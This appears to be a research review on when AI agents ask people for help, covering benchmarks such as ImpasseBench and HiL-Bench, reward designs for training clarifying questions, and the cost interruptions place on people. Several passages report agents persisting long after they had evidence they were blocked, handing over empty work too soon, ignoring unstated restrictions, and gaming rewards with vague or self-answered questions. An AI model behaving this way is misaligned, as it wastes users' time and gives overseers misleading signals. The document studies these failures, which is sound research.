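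### Continuing after the evidence is in

HiL-Bench doesn't show whether an agent that stayed silent had seen enough to know that it needed help. Chen, Zhao and colleagues address this with ImpasseBench in *Knowing When to Stop* (October 2026). They took 102 solvable software repairs and broke the environment around them, for example by making the source files read-only. In six of the twelve conditions, the agent can't finish without outside help. In the other six, it can save a repair it can't test, wait for a brief fault to clear, or report that the bug is already gone.

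For every condition that doesn't clear by itself, a set of rules defines when the agent has enough evidence. With the read-only files, an edit must have been refused, and the agent must have either learned that another account owns the files or tried and failed to change the permissions. The rules identify the first step at which a run meets this standard, and the later steps show what the agent did with the evidence.

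Chen and colleagues collected 19,371 runs from eight models. Where outside help was necessary, the agents had sufficient evidence in 98.6% of the runs, after 7.5 steps on average. They then made 38.9 more tool calls on average, and 34.0% continued until they had used all 80 steps. They could have stopped at any time by submitting their work marked as unverified, with an explanation.

The researchers then added a tool for escalating to a person, with instructions on when to use it. The agents gathered sufficient evidence as quickly as before, but afterwards they made 17.5 calls instead of 38.9, and the share that ran out of steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. The instructions may account for part of the effect, because they told the agents that handing over to a person was acceptable.

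The eight models responded very differently. For Kimi K2.5, the share of runs that used up their steps fell by 73 percentage points. The two GPT-5.6 models had never used up their steps. Qwen3-Coder-30B used the tool in only 19.7% of the runs that required outside help, and usually submitted its work as unverified instead.

For this last model, Chen and colleagues added a monitor that checks for a telling combination of errors. When the monitor finds one, it reminds the agent to review what work is still possible and offers a partly completed request for help. On a new set of tasks, requests for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5% of the runs that needed it. A script then removed the obstacle and let the agent continue, and the share of successful repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. The agent already had all the evidence before the reminder, so it may have failed to connect that evidence. But the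 monitor also made the request easier to write, so the experiment doesn't fully distinguish misjudging the situation from failing to ask.

A general difficulty with ImpasseBench is that its rules establish only that the evidence appeared in the agent's records, not that the agent drew the conclusion. A person can also read three error messages without realizing what they mean together.

Making it easier to stop can lead agents to stop too soon. In ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent handed over an empty repair because of a fault that would have cleared after two failed calls. Some requests were also hard to act on. A language model graded the requests and found that almost all named the obstacle and the help required, but 35.7% did not fully describe what the agent had already done or tested. Kimi K2.5 sent a request in 82.0% of the runs that needed one, but only 52.7% of its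 requests gave the recipient enough information.

The eight models do not include any from the GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable families, so current models may be better at stopping.

### Why agents carry on

Chen and colleagues blame training that rewards finishing. Reinforcement learning often rewards coding agents for passing tests, so an agent that stops to ask earns nothing if nobody answers. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require comparing copies of one model trained with different rewards, which ImpasseBench does not do. The GPT-5.6 models never used up their steps, which suggests that a strong coding agent need not persist until its steps run out.

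Benchmarks may add to the problem by rewarding lucky guesses. If four readings of an instruction are equally plausible, an agent that picks one at random scores 25% on average, while an agent that asks for clarification scores 0 if the benchmark provides no one to answer. A September 2025 post in Princeton University's *Latest updates and insights from the HAL community on Twitter* reports that OpenAI gave the same explanation for false statements by language models, arguing that they persist because tests reward guessing. This explanation is hard to check or to separate from the first one, because a test score affects a model only through the choices of its developers, who may train on similar tasks or release whichever version scores best.

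The third explanation, that the tools make asking awkward, has the best experimental support because researchers can change the tools without changing the model. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in several commercial harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Most harnesses had a built-in tool for asking questions, but the agents rarely used it. Some harnesses discouraged or prevented questions once the agent moved from planning to writing code, which is when most blockers appear.

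The researchers then wrote new instructions and added their own asking tool. With OpenAI's Codex harness and GPT-5.5, success rose from 7% to 53%, mainly because the researchers told the agent that it must ask and would fail otherwise. Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 improved only from 3% to 15%. It responded more when the researchers removed the original permission to skip a question if it believed that the existing code contained the answer, which raised its success rate by about a fifth. Codex seems to have needed to be told firmly to ask, while Claude Code was too confident that it could work out the answers alone.

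*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 20,160 runs that paired each of five models with each of four harnesses. How often agents asked varied more between harnesses than between models. An agent's measured tendency to ask therefore depends partly on the harness, and a developer can change it without retraining the model. But a tool for asking doesn't help an agent that hasn't noticed it needs help. Even with better tools, the best configurations in *HiL-Dynamics* remained well below what the agents achieved with full information and left many blockers unresolved.

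### Planted gaps and ordinary work

A common objection to these benchmarks is that real tasks have fewer gaps. HiL-Bench averages 3.8 blockers per task, and the agent has to resolve all of them, which lowers success rates considerably. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of resolving any one blocker, independently of the others. With three attempts per task, it would resolve every blocker in at least one attempt on 94% of tasks with one blocker, but on only 34% of tasks with four, even though its skill at asking is the same. Real misses are not independent, but the calculation shows why the share of blockers resolved is a better guide to an agent's ability than the share of tasks solved.

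HiL-Bench also leaves out gaps that an agent could fill with a sensible default, which may be the majority in ordinary work. All of its tasks are incomplete, so it can't measure how often an agent interrupts someone who has already explained everything. Suppose an agent asks in 80% of incomplete tasks and 20% of complete ones. If one task in ten is incomplete, the agent makes 8 useful interruptions and 18 needless ones in 100 tasks. A benchmark with only incomplete tasks would record the 80% rate but none of the needless interruptions.

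There is little good evidence on how common gaps in users' requests are in practice. Wen and colleagues followed three junior researchers who used a research agent for two weeks, and collected 203 cases in which a researcher rephrased a question after seeing the answer. In 176 of them, the final version contained information that the first had lacked, most often the scope of the question, such as a period or place. This shows that users do leave out things they care about, but not how often, because the sample includes only questions that someone chose to rephrase. The researchers may also have worked out what they wanted by reading the first answer.

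Some gaps are also harder to notice than the blockers in HiL-Bench, which agents tend to run into as they work. Huang and colleagues compared unclear goals with unclear restrictions on what the agent could do. When the goal was unclear or missing, the share of tasks completed fell by 57 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask. When the restrictions were unclear or missing, completion fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs that respected the restrictions fell by 73 points. A robot that doesn't know the pantry is off limits will fetch the cooker from it without running into anything that prompts it to ask, though it may be unfair to expect an agent to obey a rule that nobody mentioned.

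## Rewards that teach language models to ask

A language model that writes its own questions usually gets its main reward at the end of a task, for the final answer. Suppose a robot sent to fetch a rice cooker asks its owner what color the cooker is, then which room it is in, and brings back the right one. Both questions get the same reward, although only the second helped. If the robot asks the right question but then drops the cooker, the question earns nothing. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "honorable failure". If the robot never asks, its reward doesn't show what a question would have achieved.

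### Group-relative policy optimization

Most recent methods for training models to ask use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. Unlike the actor-critic method of Nguyen and colleagues, GRPO needs no second network. Instead, the model attempts the same task several times, and training compares each attempt with the others:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

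Training then makes every token (a word or part of a word) in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a model tries an ambiguous question five times. In two attempts it asks what the user meant and scores 1, and in the other three it guesses wrong and scores 0. The average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so the successful attempts have an advantage of 1.22 and the others have −0.82. If one successful attempt also included a pointless question, training reinforces that question as strongly as the useful one.

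If all five attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Kong and colleagues found that, early in training, this happened in 31% to 42% of groups on two sets of shorter tasks and in 76% to 81% of groups on τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks that can run to 50 turns.

More attempts would not fully solve the problem. *ECHO* (Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy, 2026) proves that a formula based only on an attempt's total score cannot recover each question's value when attempts with the same total contain questions of different value. In the paper's main test, a model must find a secret number between 1 and 100. Asking whether the number is even removes half the candidates the first time and none the second time, so the same question can deserve a large reward or none. The paper's method bases the reward for each question mainly on the share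 of remaining candidates it eliminates. A small model trained this way solved the game about as well as leading commercial models. However, most real tasks don't come with a list of candidates to count.

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) offers a more general remedy for reasoning problems. It returns the model to an intermediate step and samples several continuations, so that differences in the result reflect what the model did from that point on. In a conversation, each new continuation would also need new replies from a simulated helper. Methods for teaching models to ask have mostly added a separate reward for each question instead, which takes less computation.

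### CIGAsk

In September 2026, Li, Wu and Meng presented CIGAsk, which has one reward for what a model asks and another for when it asks. Training starts from the fine-tuned models that never asked for clarification. The model may ask up to three questions before it answers, and GPT-4o plays the user. The model receives a reward between 0 and 1 for its answer, depending on how much the answer overlaps with the correct one.

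The content reward depends on what the user's reply does to a second model's prediction:

content reward = 0.3 × [log P(correct answer, given the conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer, given the conversation without the reply)].

P comes from a model that is frozen during training. The method limits the difference in brackets to between −0.5 and 2, so one question can add at most 0.6 to the reward or subtract at most 0.15. This reward is a form of information gain, but it measures progress toward the correct answer instead of a general fall in uncertainty. A reply that makes the frozen model more certain of a wrong answer lowers the reward.

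The timing reward depends on a label in the data that marks each query as ambiguous or clear:

| Query | Model asks at least once | Model does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

One conversation shows how the rewards combine. A user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount", a tax figure, from a table that covers 2018 and 2019. The model asks which period she means, she says December 31, 2019, and the model correctly answers 73,260. Suppose the frozen model gives that answer a probability of 0.4 without her reply and 0.9 with it. The natural logarithms of these probabilities differ by 0.81, so the content reward is 0.24. The correct answer adds 1 and the timing adds 0.3, for a total reward of 1.54.

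A model guided only by a prompt asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user said she was asking about the operating loss carryforward, and the model answered 131,028. If her reply left the probability at 0.4, the content reward would be 0, and the conversation would earn only the 0.3 for timing. A model that made a lucky guess of 73,260 without asking would earn 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, which is high but less than a good question would earn.

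During training, CIGAsk combines the answer and timing rewards, compares the total across five attempts, and applies the resulting advantage to the whole attempt. It compares each question's content reward separately with those of the other questions in the group, and applies the resulting advantage only to that question. If only one attempt in the group includes a question, that question has nothing to be compared with and its content advantage is zero. The content reward therefore has little effect until the model asks fairly often, which is one reason CIGAsk needs the timing reward.

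The timing reward also favors asking in some cases where the model thinks a query is probably clear. If the model gives a query probability p of being ambiguous, the expected reward is 0.6p − 0.3 for asking and −0.3p for not asking, so asking has the higher expected reward whenever p is above one third. The threshold would be one half if not asking on a clear query also earned 0.3. (GRPO's rescaling changes the exact figures.) Li, Wu and Meng withhold that bonus so that a model gets no credit merely for not asking, which also makes the model readier to ask.

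### What each reward contributed

Li, Wu and Meng removed each reward in turn and tested the 7-billion-parameter model on 1,952 of PACIFIC's questions about financial tables and text. The scores measure overlap with the correct answer.

| Rewards besides the answer | Asked, ambiguous queries | Asked, clear queries | Score, all queries | Score when it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing and content | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 | 0.768 |
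| Content only | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 | 0.733 |
| Timing only | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 | 0.700 |
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 | 0.657 |

The timing reward accounts for most of the increase in asking, and the content reward makes the answers that follow a question more accurate. The content reward mattered much more for a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. Without it, that model still asked about as often, but its score after asking fell to nearly zero.

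The last column is an imprecise measure of how useful the questions were. If about 16% of the test queries are ambiguous, as in the training data, then about three fifths of the conversations in which the full method asked a question began with a clear query. The scores for those conversations give little evidence of whether a question recovered missing information.

These rewards don't always lead to that many needless questions. When Li, Wu and Meng applied the same method to Google's Gemma-2-9B, the model asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous queries and only 3.1% of clear ones. The Qwen model also asked for clarification on only 5.6% and 9.4% of two sets of general-knowledge questions unlike those in its training. Some of its requests were sensible, such as asking which year a user meant by "who won oscar for best director this month".

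All the main results come from a single random seed, which determines the random choices made in training, so some differences may be due to chance. Raising the timing reward from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered the overall score from 0.795 to 0.703 and made the model ask on fewer ambiguous queries, although a larger reward should encourage asking. Removing the content reward altogether lowered the score by less. Li, Wu and Meng also compared these settings on the same 1,952 questions they used for the main results, so the reported score for the setting they chose may be too high.

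The method needs a correct answer and an ambiguity label for every training query, as well as a reliable simulated user. GPT-4o plays the user. It is told exactly what the query was meant to ask, and instructed to answer only the point in question and never reveal figures. When a model with 3 billion parameters played the user instead, the trained agent asked questions on only 46.2% of ambiguous queries and its overall score fell to 0.677. In a check of eight cases, this smaller model gave an answer that matched the intended meaning only once. When asked which period it meant, for example, it said fiscal year 2019, but the intended period was the first to the second quarter. A wrong reply like this can cause a good question to receive a negative reward. A simulated user with 7 billion parameters answered all eight correctly, and training with it worked almost as well as training with GPT-4o.

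### AskBench and rewards from a checklist

AskBench, which Zhao and colleagues released in February 2026, comes with a list of the missing details for each question. Half of its 800 test conversations begin with a question that lacks details. The other half begin with a complete question that contains a confident false claim, such as that the diabetes drug metformin works by stimulating insulin secretion. The language model that plays the user also acts as judge and decides whether each message is a question or an answer.

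The same lists provide the training rewards. Before the last turn, each message earns:

- −2.0 if it gives a final answer
- −0.8 if it asks about nothing on the list
- 0.8 if it asks about some of the listed details
- 1.0 if it asks about all of them

On the last turn, a correct answer earns 1.0, a wrong answer −1.0 and another question −2.0. The content rewards don't depend on whether the detail changes the answer, so the method relies on the list containing only details that matter.

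After GRPO training on questions with missing details, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 61.5% of such questions correctly, up from 33.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model, got 56.7%. Gemini obtained every missing detail in only 12.4% of the conversations in which it answered, compared with about two thirds for the trained model. Gemini still answered most questions correctly, which suggests that many of the details weren't needed.

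Some of the trained model's improvement also has little to do with asking. On complete questions from medical exams, its accuracy rose from 65.3% to 93.6%. The training data included other medical questions, and the model evidently got better at answering such questions. The mathematics results are clearer evidence about asking, because accuracy on complete problems hardly changed (76.0% to 78.0%) while accuracy on incomplete ones rose from 42.2% to 73.0%. The share of conversations in which the model obtained every detail before answering rose from 34.0% to 83.0%.

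Reinforcement learning also avoided the worst side effects of supervised fine-tuning on similar conversations. The model asked a needless question in only 3.0% of conversations, and its score on health conversations rose from 52.6% to 60.6% instead of collapsing. A second model, trained on conversations containing false claims, corrected all of the claims before answering in 89.4% of conversations, up from 18.8%, but it also asked a needless question in 46.3% of conversations.

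The checklist rewards are only as reliable as the judge. When Zhao and colleagues had three language models judge 50 conversations, any two agreed at least 96% of the time on whether the final answer was correct. They agreed on only 60% to 80% of the earlier messages, which teach the model what to ask.

### Rewarding an agent for finding blockers

The coding and database tasks in HiL-Bench have a similar list, the blockers that annotators added to each task. Trinh and colleagues wanted to train a model to improve its Ask-F1, but that score arrives only at the end and doesn't identify which questions were good. They replaced it with:

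reward = 0.3 × relevant questions − 0.1 × irrelevant or repeated questions + share of blockers found.

Suppose a task has five blockers. An agent that finds all of them with five questions earns a reward of 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. If it also asks 15 irrelevant questions, it earns 1.0. An agent that finds four blockers with 50 questions earns 1.2 − 4.6 + 0.8 = −2.6. The penalty for irrelevant questions is mild enough to encourage exploration, because a question on this task is worth asking if it has more than about a one-in-six chance of finding a new blocker.

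Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B separately on 120 database tasks and 120 coding tasks, then tested it on 30 other tasks of each kind. In both areas, the trained model found more blockers, asked fewer irrelevant questions and completed more tasks. Training did not reward completing the task, so the higher completion rate is good evidence that the answers were useful.

Training on database tasks also improved results on coding tasks, and vice versa, though by less than training on the same kind of task. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it can't resolve. But the model may simply have learned to ask more readily, which would account for part of the transfer because every task in both areas has several blockers and the same tool for asking. Testing the trained model on tasks with no missing information would help separate the two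 explanations, because a model that had only learned to ask more readily would ask there too.

### Information gain for tool-using agents

A list of missing details takes work to prepare. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, needs only a full written description of what the user wants. It trains a small model, the clarifier, to work beside an agent that handles retail and airline requests. After each tool call, the clarifier either asks the user one question or stays silent. Its reward is

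average log P(each token of the user's goal, given the conversation and the reply) − the same average without the question and reply.

In one example, a customer wants to exchange black sneakers for gray ones and pay with a gift card. Asking whether she still wants the gray sneakers adds no new information and earns −0.05. Asking how she wants to pay gets the gift card number and earns 0.65. Not asking always earns 0, so the clarifier learns to ask only when it expects the reply to help, without needing any labels for ambiguity.

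With a Qwen3-8B agent, the trained clarifier raised the success rate from 15.4% to 17.8%, almost the 18% that the agent reached when the user explained everything at the start. The untrained clarifier lowered it slightly, to 14.9%, and asked 4.2 questions per task, compared with 1.3 for the trained one. Across five agents, the paper reports an average gain of 3.7 percentage points, although the gains it lists for the individual agents average 3.4. The test had only 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, so the Qwen agent's gains amount to about two retail tasks and one or two airline tasks.

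The reward has the usual weakness of information gain because it covers every detail in the goal description, even the customer's name and zip code.

### InfoPO

Kong and colleagues, whose paper appeared in March 2026, reward a reply for changing the agent's next action. They record what the agent did after the reply, then calculate how probable that action would have been if the reply had been "No information found." The reward is

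average log P(each token of the next action, given the reply) − the same average with the reply replaced.

Suppose the robot would go to the kitchen with probability 0.7 and the pantry with probability 0.3. It asks its owner where the cooker is, she says it is in the pantry, and the probability of going there rises to 0.95. If the robot then goes to the pantry, the reward for the question is log(0.95/0.3) = 1.15. If it asks about the color instead and she says "red", the probabilities stay the same and the reward is zero. InfoPO's reward is therefore closer than ordinary information gain to the value of a question, and this part of it can be calculated without a correct answer.

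But a reply can change an action without improving it. If the owner is wrong about the pantry, her answer still earns 1.15. A reply can also raise the reward by changing only the agent's wording. If the robot writes "fetch the red cooker" after hearing the color, the word "red" becomes more probable even though the robot goes to the same place.

InfoPO limits these problems by also rewarding success at the task. It multiplies the information advantage by a weight that is highest when all attempts in a group get the same task score and falls toward zero as their scores spread out. The information reward therefore has the most influence when the model would otherwise learn nothing from GRPO.

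With Qwen2.5-7B, InfoPO averaged 0.455 over a mixture of tasks, compared with 0.410 for the best of three other reinforcement learning methods. The average fell to 0.400 without the variable weight and to 0.312 without the task reward. In a collaborative programming test, the agent completed 42.6% of tasks, versus 35.2% for the best alternative. The improvement was much smaller on τ²-Bench, where success on telecom tasks rose from 17.5% to 18.1%. During training, the highest information rewards gradually moved to the first few turns, as the agent learned to clarify the request before acting.

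The five methods need quite different information about each training task:

| Method | Reward for timing | Reward for content | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIGAsk (Li, Wu and Meng) | +0.3, −0.3 or 0, depending on whether the query is ambiguous | Higher probability of the correct answer under a frozen model | Correct answer, and whether the query is ambiguous |
| AskBench (Zhao and colleagues) | −2.0 for answering before the last turn | 0.8 or 1.0 for asking about listed details, −0.8 for asking about anything else | Correct answer and list of missing details |
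| HiL-Bench (Trinh and colleagues) | None; silence earns 0 | +0.3 or −0.1 per question, plus the share of blockers found | List of blockers and their answers |
| *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* | None; silence earns 0 | Higher probability of the user's goal under the current model | Full description of the goal |
| InfoPO (Kong and colleagues) | None | Higher probability of the agent's next action under the current model | A score for the task |

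All five also need a simulated helper who has the missing information.

### Asking always and never asking

A reward for finding information, with no penalty for useless requests, teaches a model to make far more requests than it needs. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) shows this with calls to chemistry software. When a model was rewarded only for how many of the necessary calls it made, it made 18.3 calls per question, although 3.2 were enough on average. Half of the calls were repeats, and in 97% of cases the model used up its allowance without giving an answer. Adding a penalty for unnecessary calls prevented this.

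The penalty for asking people questions has to be the right size. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) adds a reward for questions that reduce uncertainty about a patient's condition. It notes that a small weight on this reward may leave the agent with too little information, while a large one may lead it to ask too much.

Training only on incomplete requests can also teach a model to ask too much. AskBench's rewards heavily penalize early answers, and the model never trains on requests that need no question. On IN3, training raised the share of vague instructions the model asked about from 64.7% to 94.1%, but lowered the share of complete instructions it answered directly from 100% to 62.5%. These percentages fit a sample of only 17 vague and 8 complete instructions, so the drop probably amounts to three instructions. Still, one would expect a drop from rewards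 that never favor answering immediately.

The rewards that He and colleagues use for their household robot include that case. Staying quiet earns 1 when no question is needed and −1 when one is. Asking earns 1 − c when a question is needed and −c when it isn't, where c is the penalty for asking. If a question is needed with probability p, asking earns more on average when p is above (1 + c)/3. With no penalty, this threshold is one third, the same as in CIGAsk's timing reward, and with a penalty of 0.2 it rises to 0.4.

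Poor early questions can lead to the opposite failure, in which the model never asks. If its questions bring back nothing useful, attempts that include them score no better than guesses, and any penalty for asking lowers their score further. Training then reduces how often the model asks, which leaves fewer questions to learn from. HiL-Bench's reward carries this risk because it subtracts 0.1 for each irrelevant question but has no penalty for staying silent. To discourage the agent from avoiding questions, Trinh and colleagues give the coverage reward only when it finds at least one blocker, but this rule changes nothing because an agent that finds no blockers already has a coverage of zero.

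CIGAsk's timing reward penalizes the model for not asking about an ambiguous query, no matter how bad its questions are at first. The content reward can then improve those questions. The ablation is consistent with this explanation, since the model with neither reward asked about only 8.7% of ambiguous queries.

### Questions that don't ask anything

A model can also produce a message that counts as a question but gives the user nothing to answer. Li, Wu and Meng found two common forms. In one, the model restates the query as a statement, such as "You want the operating loss carryforward." In the other, it answers its own question, as in "Which year do you mean? 2019," and carries on without waiting for the user. Removing the timing reward roughly doubled the rate of failed questions.

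The timing reward depends on whether the model chose to ask, not on what it wrote. A likely reason it helps is that a model that asks more often during training produces more questions to compare, and the content reward can then favor the ones that draw a useful reply. CIGAsk also subtracts 0.3 for a malformed question.

Vague questions are harder to rule out because they work when the simulated user is generous with information. In early experiments for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, the clarifier learned to keep asking whether the user wanted to add anything. The simulated user responded by revealing the next part of the goal, so the question earned a high reward. The researchers switched to a stricter simulated user for training, which replies "No, that's all" to such questions, and used the ordinary one only for testing.

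A stricter simulated user makes the reward harder to exploit, but it may teach the agent to avoid questions that some real people would answer helpfully. Kong and colleagues kept a cooperative user and checked afterward whether the agent had exploited the reward. Of the turns with the highest information rewards, 58.8% were targeted questions and 12.4% were general ones. Without the variable weight on the information reward, general questions became much more frequent and conversations grew longer.

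Having another language model grade the questions is not a good substitute for the information reward. In the tool-agent experiments, replacing the reward with such a judge left success on retail tasks at 18.3% but lowered success on airline tasks from 17.3% to 8.0%. The clarifier had trained only on retail tasks, so it may have learned questions that looked good there but were of little use elsewhere.

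### Rewards that drift with the model

If the reward is calculated from the probabilities of the model being trained, it changes as the model learns. The same question and reply can get a reward of 0.5 early in training and 0.1 later, even though they are just as useful.

Li, Wu and Meng tested this by letting the current model replace the frozen one in CIGAsk's content reward. The overall score fell from 0.795 to 0.607, and the score after asking fell from 0.768 to 0.359. The model asked on 23.3% of ambiguous queries instead of 87.3%. In this experiment, the changing reward produced worse results than having no content reward at all. The average reward rose only from 0.47 to 0.53 during training, compared with 0.62 to 0.78 with the frozen model. This small rise suggests that the changing reward gave the model little consistent guidance. If the model had instead learned to inflate its own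 reward, the average should have climbed while performance fell.

However, InfoPO and the tool-agent clarifier both score questions with the current model, and both improved. The clarifier may be less vulnerable because it only writes questions, and a separate agent does the task. In CIGAsk, the same model asks and answers, so training it to answer directly changes the probabilities behind its content reward. InfoPO has that problem too, but it gives the information reward less weight when task scores can guide learning. No experiment has compared frozen and current models across all three methods, and the CIGAsk test used one random seed, so it is too early to say that a frozen model is always necessary.

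## What questions cost the people who answer

Training methods that penalize questions usually apply the same penalty to all of them. CIGAsk subtracts 0.3 when a model asks about a clear query, however long the user would take to reply. HiL-Bench's training reward subtracts 0.1 for any irrelevant question.

A question from an agent interrupts the person who answers it, takes time to answer, and can delay other work. Suppose a procurement manager is drafting a contract when one of her AI purchasing agents asks for the longest acceptable delivery time. She has to stop, read the question, and perhaps look through a file before she can reply, and then find her place in the contract again. While she works out the answer, other agents that need her have to wait. If she is in a meeting when the question arrives, the purchase may be delayed until she comes out.

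Reducing one part of the burden can increase another. If her agents save their questions and send them together, they interrupt her less often, but the purchases wait longer. If an agent offers her three suppliers to choose from, she can reply with one word, but she has to read about all three first.

### Evidence on interruption and waiting

It is now fairly common for several agents to share one person. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that more than 10% of users of OpenAI's Codex run three or more agents at once at some point each week. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, describe human attention as the bottleneck for what agents produce at the company. By August 2026, agents in interactive sessions there were working six hours for every hour an employee worked.

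*An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that, in the same study, agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. This probably overstates the time lost to unanswered questions, because an agent that has finished its work also waits for its next instruction. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project that analyzes coding-agent sessions, measures the gap before every message from the user. Only a small minority of these gaps last more than an hour, so most replies come fairly soon, but those long gaps account for about 90% of the idle time. Some of them must be nights and weekends, so an agent that stops to ask a question at six in the evening may wait all night for the answer.

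The evidence on interruption itself is weaker and comes mostly from self-reports. One Anthropic engineer complained that agents ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, attributes this to agents lacking information about what the engineer is doing, which they need to judge whether a request justifies an interruption. Some employees have responded by building an agent to sort other agents' requests. The software engineer Osmani, in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, recommends from experience rather than measurement that people review the work of four agents in one sitting, since returning to each one separately means recovering the context every time. In the robot trial by Jiang and colleagues, operators reported a lower workload with the policy that sent fewer alerts, which suggests that the number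 of interruptions matters, although the learned alerts also led to useful help more often.

### Policies that take the cost as an input

The right penalty depends on who is answering and where. A driver may accept a short spoken question but not a long answer, while someone at a desk may prefer to read a long answer and skip the question. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, therefore trained one model that receives the costs along with the query. Its reward is

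accuracy − α × (number of clarifying questions) − β × (number of words in the final answer),

where accuracy runs from 0 to 100. The model can guess what the user means, list answers to several meanings, or ask one question first.

One test question asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, which could refer to the men's or the women's team. If the two are equally likely, the model can answer correctly for either, and listing both answers takes ten extra words, then guessing scores 50 on average, asking scores 100 − α, and listing scores 100 − 10β. At α = 2 and β = 5, asking is best, with 98. At α = 20 and β = 0.1, listing is best, with 99. If 90% of users mean the men's team and both penalties are high, at α = 20 and β = 5, the model should guess, because guessing scores 90, asking 80, and listing 50.

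To train the model, Berant and colleagues generated 192 conversations with a simulated user for each query, drawing the costs at random. A guess can earn a high reward by luck, so they averaged each strategy's reward over all the query's meanings. They fine-tuned the model on the best conversations that followed the best strategy for those costs, and repeated the process three times. The table compares how often the trained model, Gemma 2 9B, and two larger models that were only told the costs asked the user a question when given general-knowledge queries.

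| Model | Asked at α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions as the cost of asking rose. Gemini 3 Flash adjusted in the right direction, but it still listed several answers about 60% of the time when the cost of words was high. Both are older models, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. At costs it had not seen in training, the trained model asked at rates between those for the nearest costs it had seen.

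Its choices in individual cases were less reliable. When raising α from 0 to 20 changed whether asking was the best choice, the model switched correctly in 45% of cases on the general-knowledge questions and 62% on PACIFIC, the financial questions that Li, Wu and Meng also used. On ambiguous PACIFIC questions, its average reward was 54.3, compared with 45.5 for always asking and 42.4 for always answering at once. Choosing the best strategy in hindsight for each question and set of costs would have given an average of 65.2.

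Someone still has to set the costs, and Berant and colleagues leave inferring them from users' behavior to later work. Their formula also distinguishes only some kinds of effort. Its word count covers reading the final answer but not the question, so it penalizes a long question no more than a short one. It also treats a question that sends the user to find a contract the same as one about the year.

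### One person, several agents

The model by Wang and colleagues assigns separate penalties to delays, searches and questions. Time is divided into periods, each long enough for an agent to make one search or do one unit of other work. An unfinished task adds a delay penalty in every period, and each search adds its own penalty. Each question adds one penalty for notifying the person and another if the person answers. The person is available in only some periods and answers at most one question in each, so the delay penalty already accounts for the attention that other tasks lose while they wait.

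An agent can search before it asks. It can also keep searching afterwards, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. Let p be the probability that the records contain the missing fact, and s the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

q(k) = p s (1 − s)ᵏ / (1 − p + p (1 − s)ᵏ).

The numerator is the probability that the fact is in the records, k searches miss it and the next finds it. The denominator is the probability that k searches all fail, either because the fact isn't in the records or because the searches miss it. With p = 0.6 and s = 0.5, the chance that the next search succeeds falls from 0.30 to 0.21 after one failure, 0.14 after two and 0.04 after four.

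Suppose that each period of delay costs 1, an answer costs 1, a search costs 0.1, and the manager is available half the time. An agent with no other work should ask at once if notifying her costs 1.5 or less. If notifying her costs 3, it should ask only after one search has failed; if 8, after three; and if 60, after six. Once it has asked, the notification cost no longer matters, and it should keep searching in periods when she is away until five searches have failed. Withdrawing the question spares her the work of answering, but a reward that assigns a single cost to each question would not count that saving.

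#### Why other work can make asking sooner worthwhile

An agent that has other work to do can seem to have less reason to bother anyone. Wang and colleagues prove that the opposite can be true. Take the same costs, set the notification cost at 1, and suppose the records contain the fact with probability 0.5 and one search is enough to find it if so. These are the expected total costs:

| Agent's other work | Search first | Ask first |
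|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with no other work might as well spend the period searching. If it has one unit of work left, searching delays that work, but asking doesn't, because the manager can answer while the agent works. Asking first also raises the manager's chance of being needed from 50% to 75%. The difference in cost is small here, but the pattern is common. When agents could search repeatedly, an extra unit of work increased the expected number of answers under the best policy in at least 88% of the settings that Wang and colleagues examined.

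#### Why a ranking made agent by agent fails

When several questions are waiting, the manager could score each agent on its own urgency and its chance of finding the answer alone, then answer the agent with the highest score. No such score works in every case. Suppose the manager is always available and three tasks are waiting. Task A loses 4 units of value per period of delay, and a search has a 75% chance of settling it. Task B loses 1 unit per period, and a search has a 10% chance of settling it. Task C loses 0.5 units per period, and only the manager can settle it.

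| Tasks waiting | Total cost if she answers A first | If she answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

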